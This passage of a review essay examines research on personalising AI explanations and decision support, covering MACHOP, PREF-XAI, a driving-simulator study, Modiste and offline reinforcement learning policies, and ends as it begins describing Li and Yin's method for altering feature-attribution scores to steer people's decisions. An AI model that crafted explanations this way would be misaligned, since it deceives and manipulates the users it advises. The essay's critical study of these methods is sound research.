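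These measurements are more useful than the assumptions researchers sometimes make in simulations. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), for example, counts a pairwise choice as one unit of effort and a ranking of k items as k units, but acknowledges that the true relationship may be different. This assumption alone can make a method look more or less efficient.

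A sorting algorithm can also build a complete ranking from a modest number of pairwise comparisons, by using earlier answers to estimate where a new item belongs and comparing it only with nearby items. *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022) applied this idea to flaws in medical images. Ranking 50 images took about 210 comparisons instead of the 1,225 needed to compare every pair. An expert spent 3.17 seconds on each comparison instead of 1.23, presumably because more of the pairs were similar, but the total time fell from 25 minutes to under 11. Agreement between raters was slightly higher than with all 1,225 comparisons.

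Reading the explanations is probably what takes people the most effort when they compare them. A job offer in the experiment by Zintgraf and colleagues had three attributes, which people can take in at a glance, whereas comparing two Sudoku steps requires following both arguments, and ranking ten rules requires understanding all ten. No one appears to have compared pairwise questions with rankings for the kinds of explanation that MACHOP and PREF-XAI use.

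### Whether people give the same answer twice

Both systems assume that a person has stable preferences to discover. Asking the same questions again later can test this assumption. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices they had originally described as slight preferences were less stable, so the paper tested its models only on strong preferences.

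If each person has a true favourite in every pair and chooses it with the same probability p each time, their two choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. People would then have picked the answer they liked less about 20% of the time, twice the error rate of MACHOP's artificial users. Simulations with a 10% error rate may therefore overestimate how quickly a system can learn, although the sample was small and people compared chatbot answers rather than Sudoku steps.

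The stability of people's answers also depends on how hard the choice is. In the larger of two experiments in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), most participants gave the same answer more than 90% of the time across all repeated moral dilemmas. On the controversial ones, stability ranged from 50% to 100%. These figures cover only people who answered at least 300 of the 600 questions. Only 35% of those recruited finished all of them, so the results may overstate how consistent an ordinary user would be.

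The cause of an inconsistency also matters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes separate checks for answers that change over time, with the wording of the question, or with the order of the options. Someone who changes their answer when the two options swap places may not be paying attention, while someone who changes it a week later may never have had a real preference. A system could include a few such checks among its questions and stop personalising for people whose answers are close to random. The study of MACHOP reports no repeated questions, so we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement was noise.

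The choice of pairs also affects how reliable people's answers are. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue that people answer unreliably when two options are almost identical or too different to compare. They therefore assume more noise for options far from the person's ideal, which leads their system to choose pairs a moderate distance apart. MACHOP avoids pairs with an obvious winner and pushes the two explanations apart, but it has no rule against pairs that are too different to compare.

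### Preferences without decisions

Neither the Sudoku study nor the PREF-XAI experiments show that people made correct decisions more often. Participants in the Sudoku study only chose between explanations, and the researchers didn't test whether the preferred ones helped anyone solve a puzzle. People can like one explanation but perform better with another. Sudoku also leaves out the hardest part of working with a model, detecting wrong advice, because each explanation step is a proof. The study therefore cannot show whether learning people's preferences would increase overreliance.

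Nobody read rules or made decisions in the PREF-XAI experiments. Greco and colleagues leave experiments on trust and decision-making to future work. Those experiments should closely examine cases where the network is wrong, because every rule the system can show supports the network's answer. The network was right 76.7% of the time on the home-equity data, so for nearly one applicant in four, all the available rules would support a wrong answer, and the system would rank the ones the person finds most appealing at the top.

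## Preferred against useful explanations in a driving simulator

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2024) describes experiments in a driving simulator. Unlike the experiments on MACHOP and PREF-XAI, these measured both which explanations people like and how well they decide.

In the simulator, a person directs a self-driving car through a city laid out as a seven-by-seven grid. The car does the driving, and the person chooses at each intersection whether to turn left, turn right or go straight on. A small map shows the car and its destination but not the roadblocks, which leave only one best route. An assistant that knows where the roadblocks are suggests a direction and explains it in one of three styles:

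- A written reason is a single sentence, for instance that a construction site blocks the road to the right.
- A feature map is a picture of the road ahead in which colours highlight the parts that supposedly mattered.
- A decision tree is a flowchart of true-or-false questions, with the path to the suggestion highlighted.

After each choice, the person answers yes or no when asked whether they would like more explanations of this style.

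About 30% of the time, the assistant suggests the opposite of the best direction, always with an irrelevant reason, such as the weather or the radio. In a feature map, the irrelevant reason appears as a highlighted sky. The researchers told participants about this pattern and advised them to do the opposite of any suggestion with an irrelevant reason. Someone who followed this advice perfectly would nearly always find the best route.

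### The favourite style and the best style

In the first study, 30 people drove three routes with each explanation style and then ranked the styles. They liked written reasons best and decision trees least. They also accepted wrong advice less often with written reasons than with feature maps (p = 0.002), so on average the most popular style was a good choice.

Decision trees were the least popular style and took the longest to read, but consecutive mistakes made up a smaller share of people's mistakes with trees than with either of the other styles. Silva and colleagues suggest that a tree makes it easier to see what went wrong. A system that followed only preferences would soon stop showing trees to most people.

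The researchers also grouped participants by their favourite style and found no sign that each group performed best with its favourite. Because written reasons were so popular, the other groups were probably small, and the comparison could easily have missed a real link between preference and performance. The finding is consistent with Ardent's user study, where showing people only their stated favourite worked no better than showing explanations in random order.

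*The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023), an early report on the first 17 participants, gives more detail about individuals. Five of the 17 accepted wrong advice least often with a style other than written reasons, and three more did as well with another style as with written reasons. Several people performed worst with their favourite style. Tambwekar and colleagues conclude that personalisation is crucial.

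Luck could produce much the same pattern. Suppose each person sees nine wrong suggestions with each style of explanation, and everyone has a 20% chance of accepting each one with written reasons and a 30% chance with feature maps. Written reasons are then better for everyone, but feature maps would still look better for about 22% of people, and the two styles would look equally good for another 19%. To show that people really differ, researchers would have to test them twice and find that the same style usually suited each person both times.

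### One distribution from feedback, one from mistakes

For the second study, Silva and colleagues built a system that tries to satisfy people's preferences when little is at stake and to prevent mistakes when one is likely. It begins by giving each style a penalty:

penalty = (bad × all / good) / k

Here "bad" and "good" are the numbers of bad and good responses to a style so far, "all" is their sum, and k is the number of styles with at least one bad response. The system shows each style with probability proportional to exp(−penalty), so a style with a high penalty rarely appears.

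The system does this calculation twice. It produces a preference distribution by counting a "no" to the question about seeing more of a style as a bad response, and a performance distribution by counting a wrong turn as one. A turn is wrong whether the person followed bad advice or rejected good advice, so the performance half of the system, unlike Ardent, learns from whether the person's decisions were correct.

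Finally, the system mixes the two distributions:

chance of a style = λ × its preference probability + (1 − λ) × its performance probability

To set λ, a neural network predicts which way the person will go at this intersection. If the predicted direction is the best one, λ is the probability the network gives to that prediction. Otherwise, λ is 1 minus that probability. The network learned from pilot participants and the first study, and it adjusts to each new person during the drive.

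In this example, a person has seen each style ten times. They rejected decision trees five times, written reasons twice and feature maps never. They made no wrong turns with trees, two with written reasons and five with feature maps. The preference penalties are (5 × 10 / 5) / 2 = 5 for trees, (2 × 10 / 8) / 2 = 1.25 for written reasons and 0 for feature maps. The last two columns of the table show the mixture if the network is 80% sure of its prediction.

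| Style | "No" answers | Wrong turns | Preference probability | Performance probability | Chance if the network expects the best turn (λ = 0.8) | Chance if it expects a wrong turn (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason | 2 | 2 | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Feature map | 0 | 5 | 77% | 1% | 62% | 16% |
| Decision tree | 5 | 0 | 1% | 77% | 16% | 62% |

The person therefore mostly sees their favourite style when they seem likely to choose well, and the style they dislike when they seem about to choose badly.

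These numbers follow the paper's description in words, but its printed formula has "bad × bad / good" instead of "bad × all / good", which makes every penalty smaller and the probabilities more even. In the example with λ = 0.8, the printed formula would show written reasons 42% of the time, feature maps 44% and trees 14%. It is unclear which version the researchers used in the experiment.

Both versions depend on totals as well as rates. Four bad responses in 20 give twice the penalty of two in 10, so a style can get a larger penalty just because the system has shown it more often.

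The rule for λ also has a flaw when the network's prediction is uncertain. With three possible directions, the most likely one may have a probability of only 0.4. Then λ is 0.4 if that direction is the best and 0.6 if it is wrong, so preferences count for more when the most likely choice is a mistake. Setting λ to the predicted probability of the best direction would avoid this.

### Balanced selection against four alternatives

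Sixty new people took part in the second study. Each drove three routes with balanced selection and three with one of four alternatives, in an order that varied between people. The alternatives were a random style, selection by preference alone, selection by performance alone, and written reasons for everyone.

| Balanced selection compared with | People | Wrong advice accepted | Steps beyond the shortest route | "Yes" answers during the task | Fit with preferences, rated afterwards |
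|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random style | 12 | Less (p = 0.03) | No significant difference | No significant difference | Better (p = 0.04) |
| Preference alone | 12 | Less (p = 0.02) | Fewer (p = 0.04) | Fewer (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.12) |
| Performance alone | 24 | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
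| Written reasons for everyone | 12 | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The second row is the most direct evidence in this literature that giving people the explanations they prefer can make their decisions worse. People accepted more wrong advice and took longer routes when the system used the explanation styles they asked for.

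The evidence is still weak. Five of the 16 tests in the table are significant at the usual 0.05 level, and chance alone would produce about one. But none would pass the strictest common correction for 16 tests, which requires p below about 0.003.

Selection by preference alone also received more "yes" answers during the drive, but afterwards people appeared to rate it as fitting their preferences less well than balanced selection. The second difference was not significant, and Silva and colleagues estimate that they would have needed over 60 people to confirm it. People rated selection by performance alone about as highly as balanced selection, although it ignored their answers. The researchers conclude that people cared more about reaching the destination than about seeing the style they had asked for. If that is right, a system that learns from quick yes-or-no answers may be optimising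 something people hardly care about once the task is over.

The comparison with performance alone also does not settle whether using preferences helps. Balanced selection may have beaten the random and preference-only versions only because it avoided styles that led people to make mistakes.

The last row compares personal selection with one good choice for everyone, which Ardent's user study did not do. Personal selection brought no detectable gain. Silva and colleagues welcome this result because it implies that their system can match the best style in a new setting without a separate study to identify it. But twelve people are too few to establish that the two methods are equally good. A comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the methods only if the average difference is at least about 0.8 times the standard deviation of people's individual differences.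 The system also benefited from a separate study, since its network learned partly from the first 30 participants.

### Mistakes with a warning sign

The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand so that differences between explainers wouldn't affect the comparison of styles. As a result, the explanations contain information that real ones usually lack. In the simulator, the people who designed the explanations already knew the correct turn and put a warning sign in each wrong one. A person who followed every suggestion would be right about 70% of the time, while someone who read the signs perfectly would be right nearly every time.

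The study therefore measures how easily people spot a known sign in three formats. Written reasons may have done better than feature maps because the word "weather" is easier to notice than a highlighted patch of sky. Some participants in the first study found it easier to memorise the correct explanations than to apply the rule, so the researchers increased the number of possible sentences from 6 to 47. In a pilot with 12 people, this did not significantly change the results.

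People still made mistakes with the signs, and not always because they misread the explanation. They often recognised that a suggestion was wrong but took it anyway because it pointed towards the destination and they hoped it would work this time. A different style of explanation may not help much with this kind of mistake.

Explanations without a deliberate warning can make wrong advice harder to resist. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) asked 136 people to identify 12 birds, first alone and then with a model's answer and an explanation. The model was wrong about half of the birds. Some explanations matched its answer and others didn't, but participants weren't told which. Experts who saw similar examples kept their own right answer against wrong advice 57% of the time when the examples didn't match the model's answer, but only 29% when they did. A mismatch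 served as a warning, much like the weather in the simulator, whereas faithful explanations of wrong answers misled even people who knew birds well.

Balanced selection also depends on knowing the correct turns. The system needs the correct turn before each decision to set λ and after it to count mistakes, but an assistant that knew the correct turn beforehand could simply recommend it. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this information may be hard to get and suggest outside sources such as satellite navigation. A practical version would have to estimate the risk of a mistake without knowing the correct turn, and the study doesn't show how well balanced selection would then work.

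### Whether personality predicts the right style

A system could avoid learning from each person's mistakes if a short questionnaire predicted which explanation style would help them. This would work only if the best style depended on a person's traits. If curious people are five points more accurate than others with every style, the same style is still best for everyone.

Such differences are hard to detect. With a standard deviation of 11 points, a study would need about 150 people to detect a 5-point gain from one explanation over another, by the formula used for Ardent. It would need four times as many, about 600, to detect that the gain is 5 points larger for one half of the population than for the other.

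Much of this research concerns need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that push people to think before they accept a model's advice. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, and on average they helped people with a high need for cognition more than those with a low one.

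Later studies don't show a consistent advantage for these people. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to judge eight loan applications each. Each participant worked alone, with only the model's advice, or with the advice and one of four styles of explanation. The model was right on five of the eight applications. People with a high need for cognition did not differ significantly from those with a low need for cognition in accuracy (p = 0.78) or in how difficult they found the task (p = 0.47).

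The loan study also adds to the evidence that people can benefit from explanations they find unappealing. Participants rated counterfactuals harder to understand than highlighted features, but counterfactuals had the larger estimated benefit for accuracy. Neither benefit met the study's stricter threshold for significance.

Need for cognition did seem to matter in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), which reanalysed data from 242 people in the loan study and a study on job applicants. It compared explanations of individual cases with explanations of how the model works in general. When the model was wrong and unsure, people with a low need for cognition copied its answer 28% of the time with general explanations and 11% with explanations of the case. Among people with a high need for cognition, the figures were 17% and 24%.

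A reversal like this would justify choosing explanations for each person, and the researchers suggest that analytical people may reason their way to a wrong answer when given more detail. But the finding rests on 133 decisions and a p-value of 0.041. If the decisions were spread evenly over the four groups, the fall from 28% to 11% would be about six decisions and the rise from 17% to 24% about two. I would want a replication before any system withheld explanations from people who enjoy thinking.

 

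Results for other traits are equally mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people looked for errors in plans and drafts written by AI. Surprisingly, those who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, were less accurate (odds ratio 0.72).

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) summarises a review which found that trust in AI often rises with agreeableness, openness and extraversion and falls with neuroticism. *Explain it Like I'm Me* (Khadar, Timma and colleagues, 2025) looked at behaviour as well as trust. In the study, 149 people predicted whether each of eight individuals earned more than $50,000 a year, first alone and then with a model that was right in four cases and highlighted the features behind its answers. Separate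 linear models based on demographics, experience and personality predicted almost nothing about how people used the advice.

Statistical models that allow curved relationships did show a few links. People who knew more about AI were less likely to rely on the AI model inappropriately, and a combination of openness and experience predicted confidence. Khadar and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory, and they tried many combinations of traits and outcomes, so some of the links are probably due to chance. All participants saw the same style of explanation, so the results can't show which style suits whom.

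In *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity*, Farmer and Ho (2025) compared explanation styles in a geography-guessing task. They report that openness and experience affected which style helped people and the model achieve complementarity. This finding is more relevant to choosing explanations for each person than a link between openness and confidence, but it comes from a single task.

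*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, measured only opinions. It asked 698 people to rank six kinds of explanation for decisions in written scenarios. Explanations that listed every cause were the most popular overall, but people who read about a refused loan preferred to learn what would have changed the outcome, or how they differed from someone who got a loan. Preferences depended on the situation as well as the person, so a system that learned someone's preferred kind of explanation from film recommendations might choose badly when explaining a refused loan.

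Skill at the task looks more promising than personality for predicting which explanations help a person. In the bird experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, a short identification test separated 83 experts from 53 non-experts. Experts switched to correct advice more often with similar examples than with written reasons, and the reverse was true for non-experts (p = 0.040). The researchers suggest that similar examples make the task harder for beginners, who also have to identify the birds in the examples. A preference for thinking in words or pictures had no significant effect on which explanations helped people accept correct advice, and only a marginal effect on which helped them resist wrong advice (p = 0.081).

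The researchers tested for many effects, so the result for expertise also needs replication. But it has a plausible cause, and a developer could measure expertise by giving users a few cases with known answers, without asking about their personality.

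## Modiste: choosing the form of help by whether the person was right

Bhatt, Chen and colleagues built Modiste to pick a form of help for each question and to learn from whether the person's decision was right. It needs the correct answer only after the person decides, whereas the balanced system in the driving simulator had to know the correct turn before the person chose one. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2023) describes Modiste and appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2025.

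The form of help can be no help, a model's answer or the views of other people. It could also be a style of explanation, so a developer could use Modiste to choose between heat maps and similar examples, but the experiments didn't vary explanation style. They are relevant here because they tested correctness as a feedback signal on real people, while Ardent learns only from agreement with the model.

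People using Modiste see the question and the help together and give a single answer. The screen then shows whether their answer and the help were right, so they also learn when to rely on the help.

### Estimating a person's error rate

Let r_A(x) be the probability that a particular person gets case x wrong with form of help A. A policy π is a rule that gives each form of help a chance π(A | x) of appearing with that case. The policy's expected loss is how often the person is wrong under it:

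L(π) = average over x of [sum over A of π(A | x) × r_A(x)]

Suppose someone would get a case wrong 40% of the time alone, 10% with the model's answer and 30% with other people's views. A policy that chose evenly among the three would have a loss of 26.7% on this case, compared with 10% for one that always showed the model's answer. The best policy therefore uses the form of help with the lowest error rate for each case. But Modiste starts with no information about the person, and each decision provides information only about the form of help used.

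Modiste generalises from past cases by placing them on a two-dimensional map, where similar pictures or questions lie close together. Bhatt and colleagues tried two ways of estimating error rates from this map.

The nearest-neighbour learner finds the most similar past cases, groups them by form of help and calculates how often the person was wrong in each group. In the example below, which uses hypothetical exploration bonuses, the nine nearest cases happen to include three with each form of help. The three with other people's views lie furthest from the new case, so they get a larger bonus.

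| Form of help | Three similar past decisions | Estimated error | Bonus | Error minus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong, wrong, right | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Model's answer | Right, wrong, right | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Other people's views | Wrong, right, wrong | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

If the system used estimated error alone, it would show the model's answer. With the bonus, it would show other people's views, because three distant cases are weak evidence that those views don't help.

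In the study, the nearest-neighbour learner had no such bonus. It used eight neighbours, chose the form of help at random for the first 25 cases, and after that chose at random one time in ten. With the estimates above, it would then show the model's answer 93% of the time and each of the other two forms about 3% of the time.

The linear learner, LinUCB, does use a bonus. It assumes that a person's error rate rises or falls in a straight line across the map, and it gives each form of help this score:

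score = θ_A · x − α × √(xᵀ M_A⁻¹ x)

Here x is the position of the case, θ_A contains the fitted slopes, and α sets the strength of exploration. The matrix M_A records where on the map the system has already tried form A. The system chooses the form with the lowest score. If a case lies at distance 1 from the centre of the map and the system has tried a form of help only on n identical cases, the bonus at α = 1 is 1/√(n + 1). That is 0.5 after 3 trials and 0.2 after 24. (The main text of the paper prints a plus sign before the bonus, which would make the system avoid untested help, but the detailed algorithm subtracts it.)

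The nearest-neighbour learner did better in most of the experiments, probably because, unlike a straight line, it can describe someone who needs help at both ends of the map but not in the middle.

### Three kinds of people

Bhatt and colleagues measured the error rates of 20 pilot participants, half on pictures and half on exam questions, and used them to simulate people with three profiles:

- Help makes no difference. The person is about equally accurate with every form of help, so any policy will do.
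- One form is always best. The system only has to find out which.
- The best form varies by topic. Someone may do better alone in mathematics and better with a language model in biology.

For the first profile, every policy came within about one percentage point of the best possible result. For the other two, the table shows how many percentage points each simulated person's error rate was above the lowest they could achieve. The error rates cover the last 10 of 100 decisions.

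| Policy | Pictures, one form always best | Pictures, best form varies | Exam, one form always best | Exam, best form varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never help | 9 | 50 | 18 | 22 |
| Always the model's answer | 22 | 35 | 18 | 12 |
| Always other people's views | 23 | 27 | – | – |
| Same rule for everyone | 18 | 15 | 19 | 12 |
| Modiste, linear | 17 | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| Modiste, nearest neighbours | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

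Under the "same rule for everyone", the help can vary by case but not by person. The rule is the majority vote of ten policies that Modiste had learned for other people.

The nearest-neighbour version did significantly better than the alternatives only when the best form varied. When one form was always best, the fixed policies were perfect for some people and poor for others, depending on whether the policy supplied the right form. On average they did worse than Modiste, but their results varied too much from person to person for the difference to be significant.

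Modiste takes longer to learn which form of help to give when it has more forms to choose from. In a simulation with five forms of help for pictures, its nearest-neighbour version had a total error rate of 19% after 50 decisions, 14% after 100 and 11% after 250. A system that chose among Ardent's five explainers in this way might need a similar number of decisions from each user.

### Eighty real people

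Thirty people then classified 100 pictures each, five people per policy. The pictures showed birds, cats, deer, frogs or horses, and the researchers blurred all except the birds. A simulated model named the deer and cats correctly and the other animals wrongly. The views of other people came from about 50 earlier volunteers and were informative only for horses and frogs. Over the last 10 pictures, people made fewer mistakes with the nearest-neighbour version than with any other policy, including the one that applied the same rule to everyone (p < 0.001 for each comparison).

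Modiste successfully matched help to the case in this experiment, but it didn't need to tailor that help to the person because the blurring affected everyone alike. The ideal policy was the same for everyone: no help with birds, the model for deer and cats, and other people's views for horses and frogs. A single rule could therefore have served all thirty participants. The one tested probably did worse because it was a vote among ten imperfectly learned policies.

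The set-up was also artificial because the neural network that placed the pictures on the map could itself identify animals with 89.5% accuracy. Outside an experiment, a developer with such a network would just show people its answers.

The exam task allowed for more differences between people. Fifty people, ten per policy, answered 60 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard knowledge test for language models. The help came from a GPT-3.5-generation model. It answered 91% of the questions correctly in computer science, 89% in biology and 87% in US foreign policy, but only 29% in elementary mathematics, where the researchers had deliberately lowered its accuracy.

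Both versions of Modiste beat working alone (p < 0.01), but neither beat always showing the model's answer. Most participants did better with the model, so there was little to gain from hiding its answer. Still, in many cases Modiste learned to withhold the answer on mathematics questions, particularly from people who were good at mathematics.

Participants could also do some of this selection themselves by judging when to rely on the AI. One commented that the AI struggled with mathematics, so they checked its answers there and relied on it elsewhere. Hiding bad advice helps only people who would otherwise follow it or lose time on it. But Bhatt and colleagues found that Modiste's policies worked less well for people who often accepted wrong help or rejected correct help, possibly because these people's errors gave the system a noisier signal to learn from.

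The exam study scored only 100 answers per policy, ten from each of ten people. If about 20% of answers are wrong, chance alone could shift the difference between two policies by roughly 11 percentage points either way. The study could therefore have missed a useful advantage of Modiste over always showing the model's answer.

Scoring only the last 10 decisions also leaves out how accurate people were while the system was still learning which help to give. The nearest-neighbour version chose help at random for 25 of the 60 exam questions, or 42% of the session. That would matter little over months of use, but a person who needs help with only 60 decisions might do better with a sensible fixed rule.

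### What stronger models change

By the accuracy formula, hiding the model from people who cannot tell good advice from bad improves their accuracy only on topics where they are more accurate than the model. Suppose someone gets 80% of mathematics questions right alone and follows the model half the time, whether or not it is right. If the model is right 29% of the time, seeing its advice lowers their accuracy by 25.5 percentage points, to 54.5%. Advice from a model that is right 98% of the time raises their accuracy by 9 points, to 89%, so hiding it would make them less accurate. As models become more accurate than people on every topic in a task, more people fit the profile where one form of help is always best, and that form is the same for nearly all of them.

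Current models are already at this point on many tasks with short, checkable answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) excluded one set of factual questions from the main analysis in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* because GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of them correctly. On the remaining, harder tasks, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of several people was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the items. Choosing between the two answers by stated confidence raised accuracy to only 69.3%.

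Choosing between people's answers and a model's has more room to improve accuracy on tasks that are still hard for models. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) deliberately selected such tasks, including spotting deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three people, voting without help, were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The people were right where the model was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so always picking the correct answer when either had it would have been right 78.0% of the time.

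But nobody has a perfect selector. The researchers tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they chose the best selection rule for each combination in hindsight, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better of the person and the model.

When people saw Sonnet's top three answers with short reasons, their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% without help. On the items it got right, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help. The study didn't isolate the effect of the help, but the pattern suggests that withholding a strong model's answer could still help on items the model gets wrong. The system would have to recognise those items in advance, and confidence scores mostly failed to identify them on these tasks.

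A theoretical paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), describes the same problem. A person and a model together can do better than either alone only when the model is good enough to help the person but not good enough to replace them. That range narrows as the person and the model have more information in common.

Some evidence points the other way. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) let people discuss MMLU questions with a language model, and found that the model's accuracy alone did not predict how well the pair would do. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) extends this work. People alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o alone 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. They also improved on questions that GPT-4o could not solve alone, so they were doing more than copying its answers. GPT-4o is far behind the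 best current models, so the size of the gain may be different with those models.

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), 1,600 people played a game about fighting wildfires. The AI ruled out some actions, and the person chose among the rest. People who had this help outperformed people playing alone by about 30%. They also outperformed the AI by more than 2%, although the AI was much better than unaided people. A system like Modiste could offer such a shortlist as one of its forms of help.

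### Getting correct answers in time

Modiste's main limitation is that it needs the correct answer soon after each decision. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this and leave delayed feedback to future work. Suppose a radiologist reads 40 scans a day and laboratory results take two working weeks. The radiologist would make 400 decisions before the first result arrived, several times as many as anyone made in the study.

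A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. A system that learned only from approved loans could misjudge which form of help prevents wrong refusals. Hospitals have a similar problem, because they are more likely to order a conclusive test when a doctor already suspects something.

The person may also change in the meantime. Participants in the exam study learned within an hour where the model was weak, so an error rate measured on their first 20 questions could be out of date by the last 20.

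One way around the delay is to learn from past decisions. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) recorded the decisions of 142 people who received different kinds of help, calculated a policy from these records, and tested it on new people. This approach is called offline because the policy doesn't change while people use it. An organisation could wait for the correct answers to its old cases and inspect the policy before anyone relied on it.

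In their task, people chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person, for instance someone who wants to become more flexible. The system could offer no help, an explanation without a recommendation, both together, or both on request. It chose according to five facts:

- whether the person scored high or low on need for cognition;
- which of four considerations decided the case, such as safety or the person's goal;
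- whether the AI's advice was right;
- how well the person had done on earlier questions of this type;
- how well they had done on three questions at the start.

These facts define 64 situations. For each situation s and form of help a, the system keeps a value Q(s, a) and updates it after every recorded decision:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + η × (r + γ × best Q in the next situation − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward, η is the size of the update, and γ is the weight on future rewards. For the policy that maximised accuracy, r was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and γ was 0, so the value estimates how often people in that situation were right with that help. The 142 people made 3,408 decisions in this part of the study, an average of 13 for each of the 256 combinations of situation and help.

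Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) argue in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a later version of the paper, that full reinforcement learning suits this problem better than methods like Modiste's, because it accounts for how help now affects later decisions. However, with γ set to 0, the accuracy policy didn't account for later decisions either.

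In two experiments with 316 and 964 people, the accuracy policy led to significantly more right answers than always showing a recommendation with an explanation. In the larger experiment, it also beat showing explanations alone and choosing the help at random. Some groups achieved complementarity, meaning they were right more often with the policy than either they or the AI were alone. In the smaller experiment, people with a high need for cognition were right 59% of the time alone and 75% with the policy, while the AI was right 71.4% of the time.

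A policy that aimed to teach people the task was less successful, beating the accuracy policy only in the smaller experiment and only for people with a low need for cognition. In the larger experiment, people in this group learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they also followed wrong advice more often. An explanation can therefore teach someone about a subject and still mislead them about a particular case.

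A serious caveat to the accuracy results is that the system knew whether the AI's advice was right before deciding whether to show it, and it mostly hid wrong advice. Harvard's engineering school describes this input as the AI's confidence, but in the experiments it was whether the advice was actually correct. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and the safety tasks showed that real confidence scores are much less reliable.

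Even with this advantage, people made many mistakes. They would have reached about 88% accuracy instead of 75% if they had accepted all the right advice and kept their usual 59% accuracy when the system hid wrong advice. Personality contributed little to the choice of help, since the accuracy policies for people with high and low need for cognition did not differ significantly (p = 0.10). Most of the gain therefore probably came from knowing when the AI was wrong.

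### Testing people with a few known answers

In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of known correct answers needed to learn about a person. They occasionally inserted a puzzle with a known solution and deliberately showed wrong advice with it. After two such puzzles, they could predict with 92% accuracy whether someone was in the half of participants who overrelied more. This can work because a person's rate of overreliance stays fairly stable during a session, as *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* reports.

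They then assigned 526 people to different policies. For overreliers, the matched policy hid the advice whenever the AI was uncertain. For everyone else, it always showed the advice, usually before they answered. The table gives people's accuracy minus the AI's, in percentage points.

| Policy | Overreliers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the person's group | +3 | +5 |
| Matched to the other group | −3 | +8 |
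| Always show advice first | −3 | +9 |
| Random | −10 | +9 |

The matched policy significantly helped overreliers but brought no significant gain across all participants. The table suggests that giving everyone the overreliers' policy would have been simpler and at least as good as personalising it, with overreliers still scoring +3 and the others +8. The others also answered faster with that policy, taking 40 seconds per puzzle instead of 51. The policy again depended on information a real system would lack, because the researchers counted the AI as uncertain exactly when its advice was wrong.

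Online tutoring avoids the shortage of correct answers because the software can mark every response immediately. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) compares policies that choose the best kind of help for each question with policies that also consider the student's ability and speed. The personalized policies may do no better, and the simpler ones may find effective help sooner because they can pool data from every student who answers the same question.

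## Explanations built on a model of the person's reasoning

Ardent can reorder its explanations but not change their content, because each one comes from an existing explainer. In each of three experiments, researchers built a model of how people reason about a task and used it to decide what the explanation would contain.

### Feature scores built to produce a decision

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) asked whether a computer could automatically rewrite a model's explanations to mislead people about the model. In earlier research, people had done this by hand, for instance to hide a sensitive feature. Li and Yin worked with explanations that give each feature of a case a score. If an AI predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, a positive score for education means education counted towards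 "more", and a negative score means it counted against. LIME and SHAP, two common explainers, calculate such scores.

The researchers first recorded the decisions of 272 people, who judged 15 cases each. Everyone saw the AI's answer with scores from LIME or SHAP, or with scores that the researchers had altered by randomly removing some and exaggerating others. For each task, the researchers then trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the AI's answer and the scores. They trained it on everybody's decisions, so it describes people in general and not any individual.

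To steer a decision, someone chooses a target answer for a case, and the computer looks for scores that make people likely to give it:

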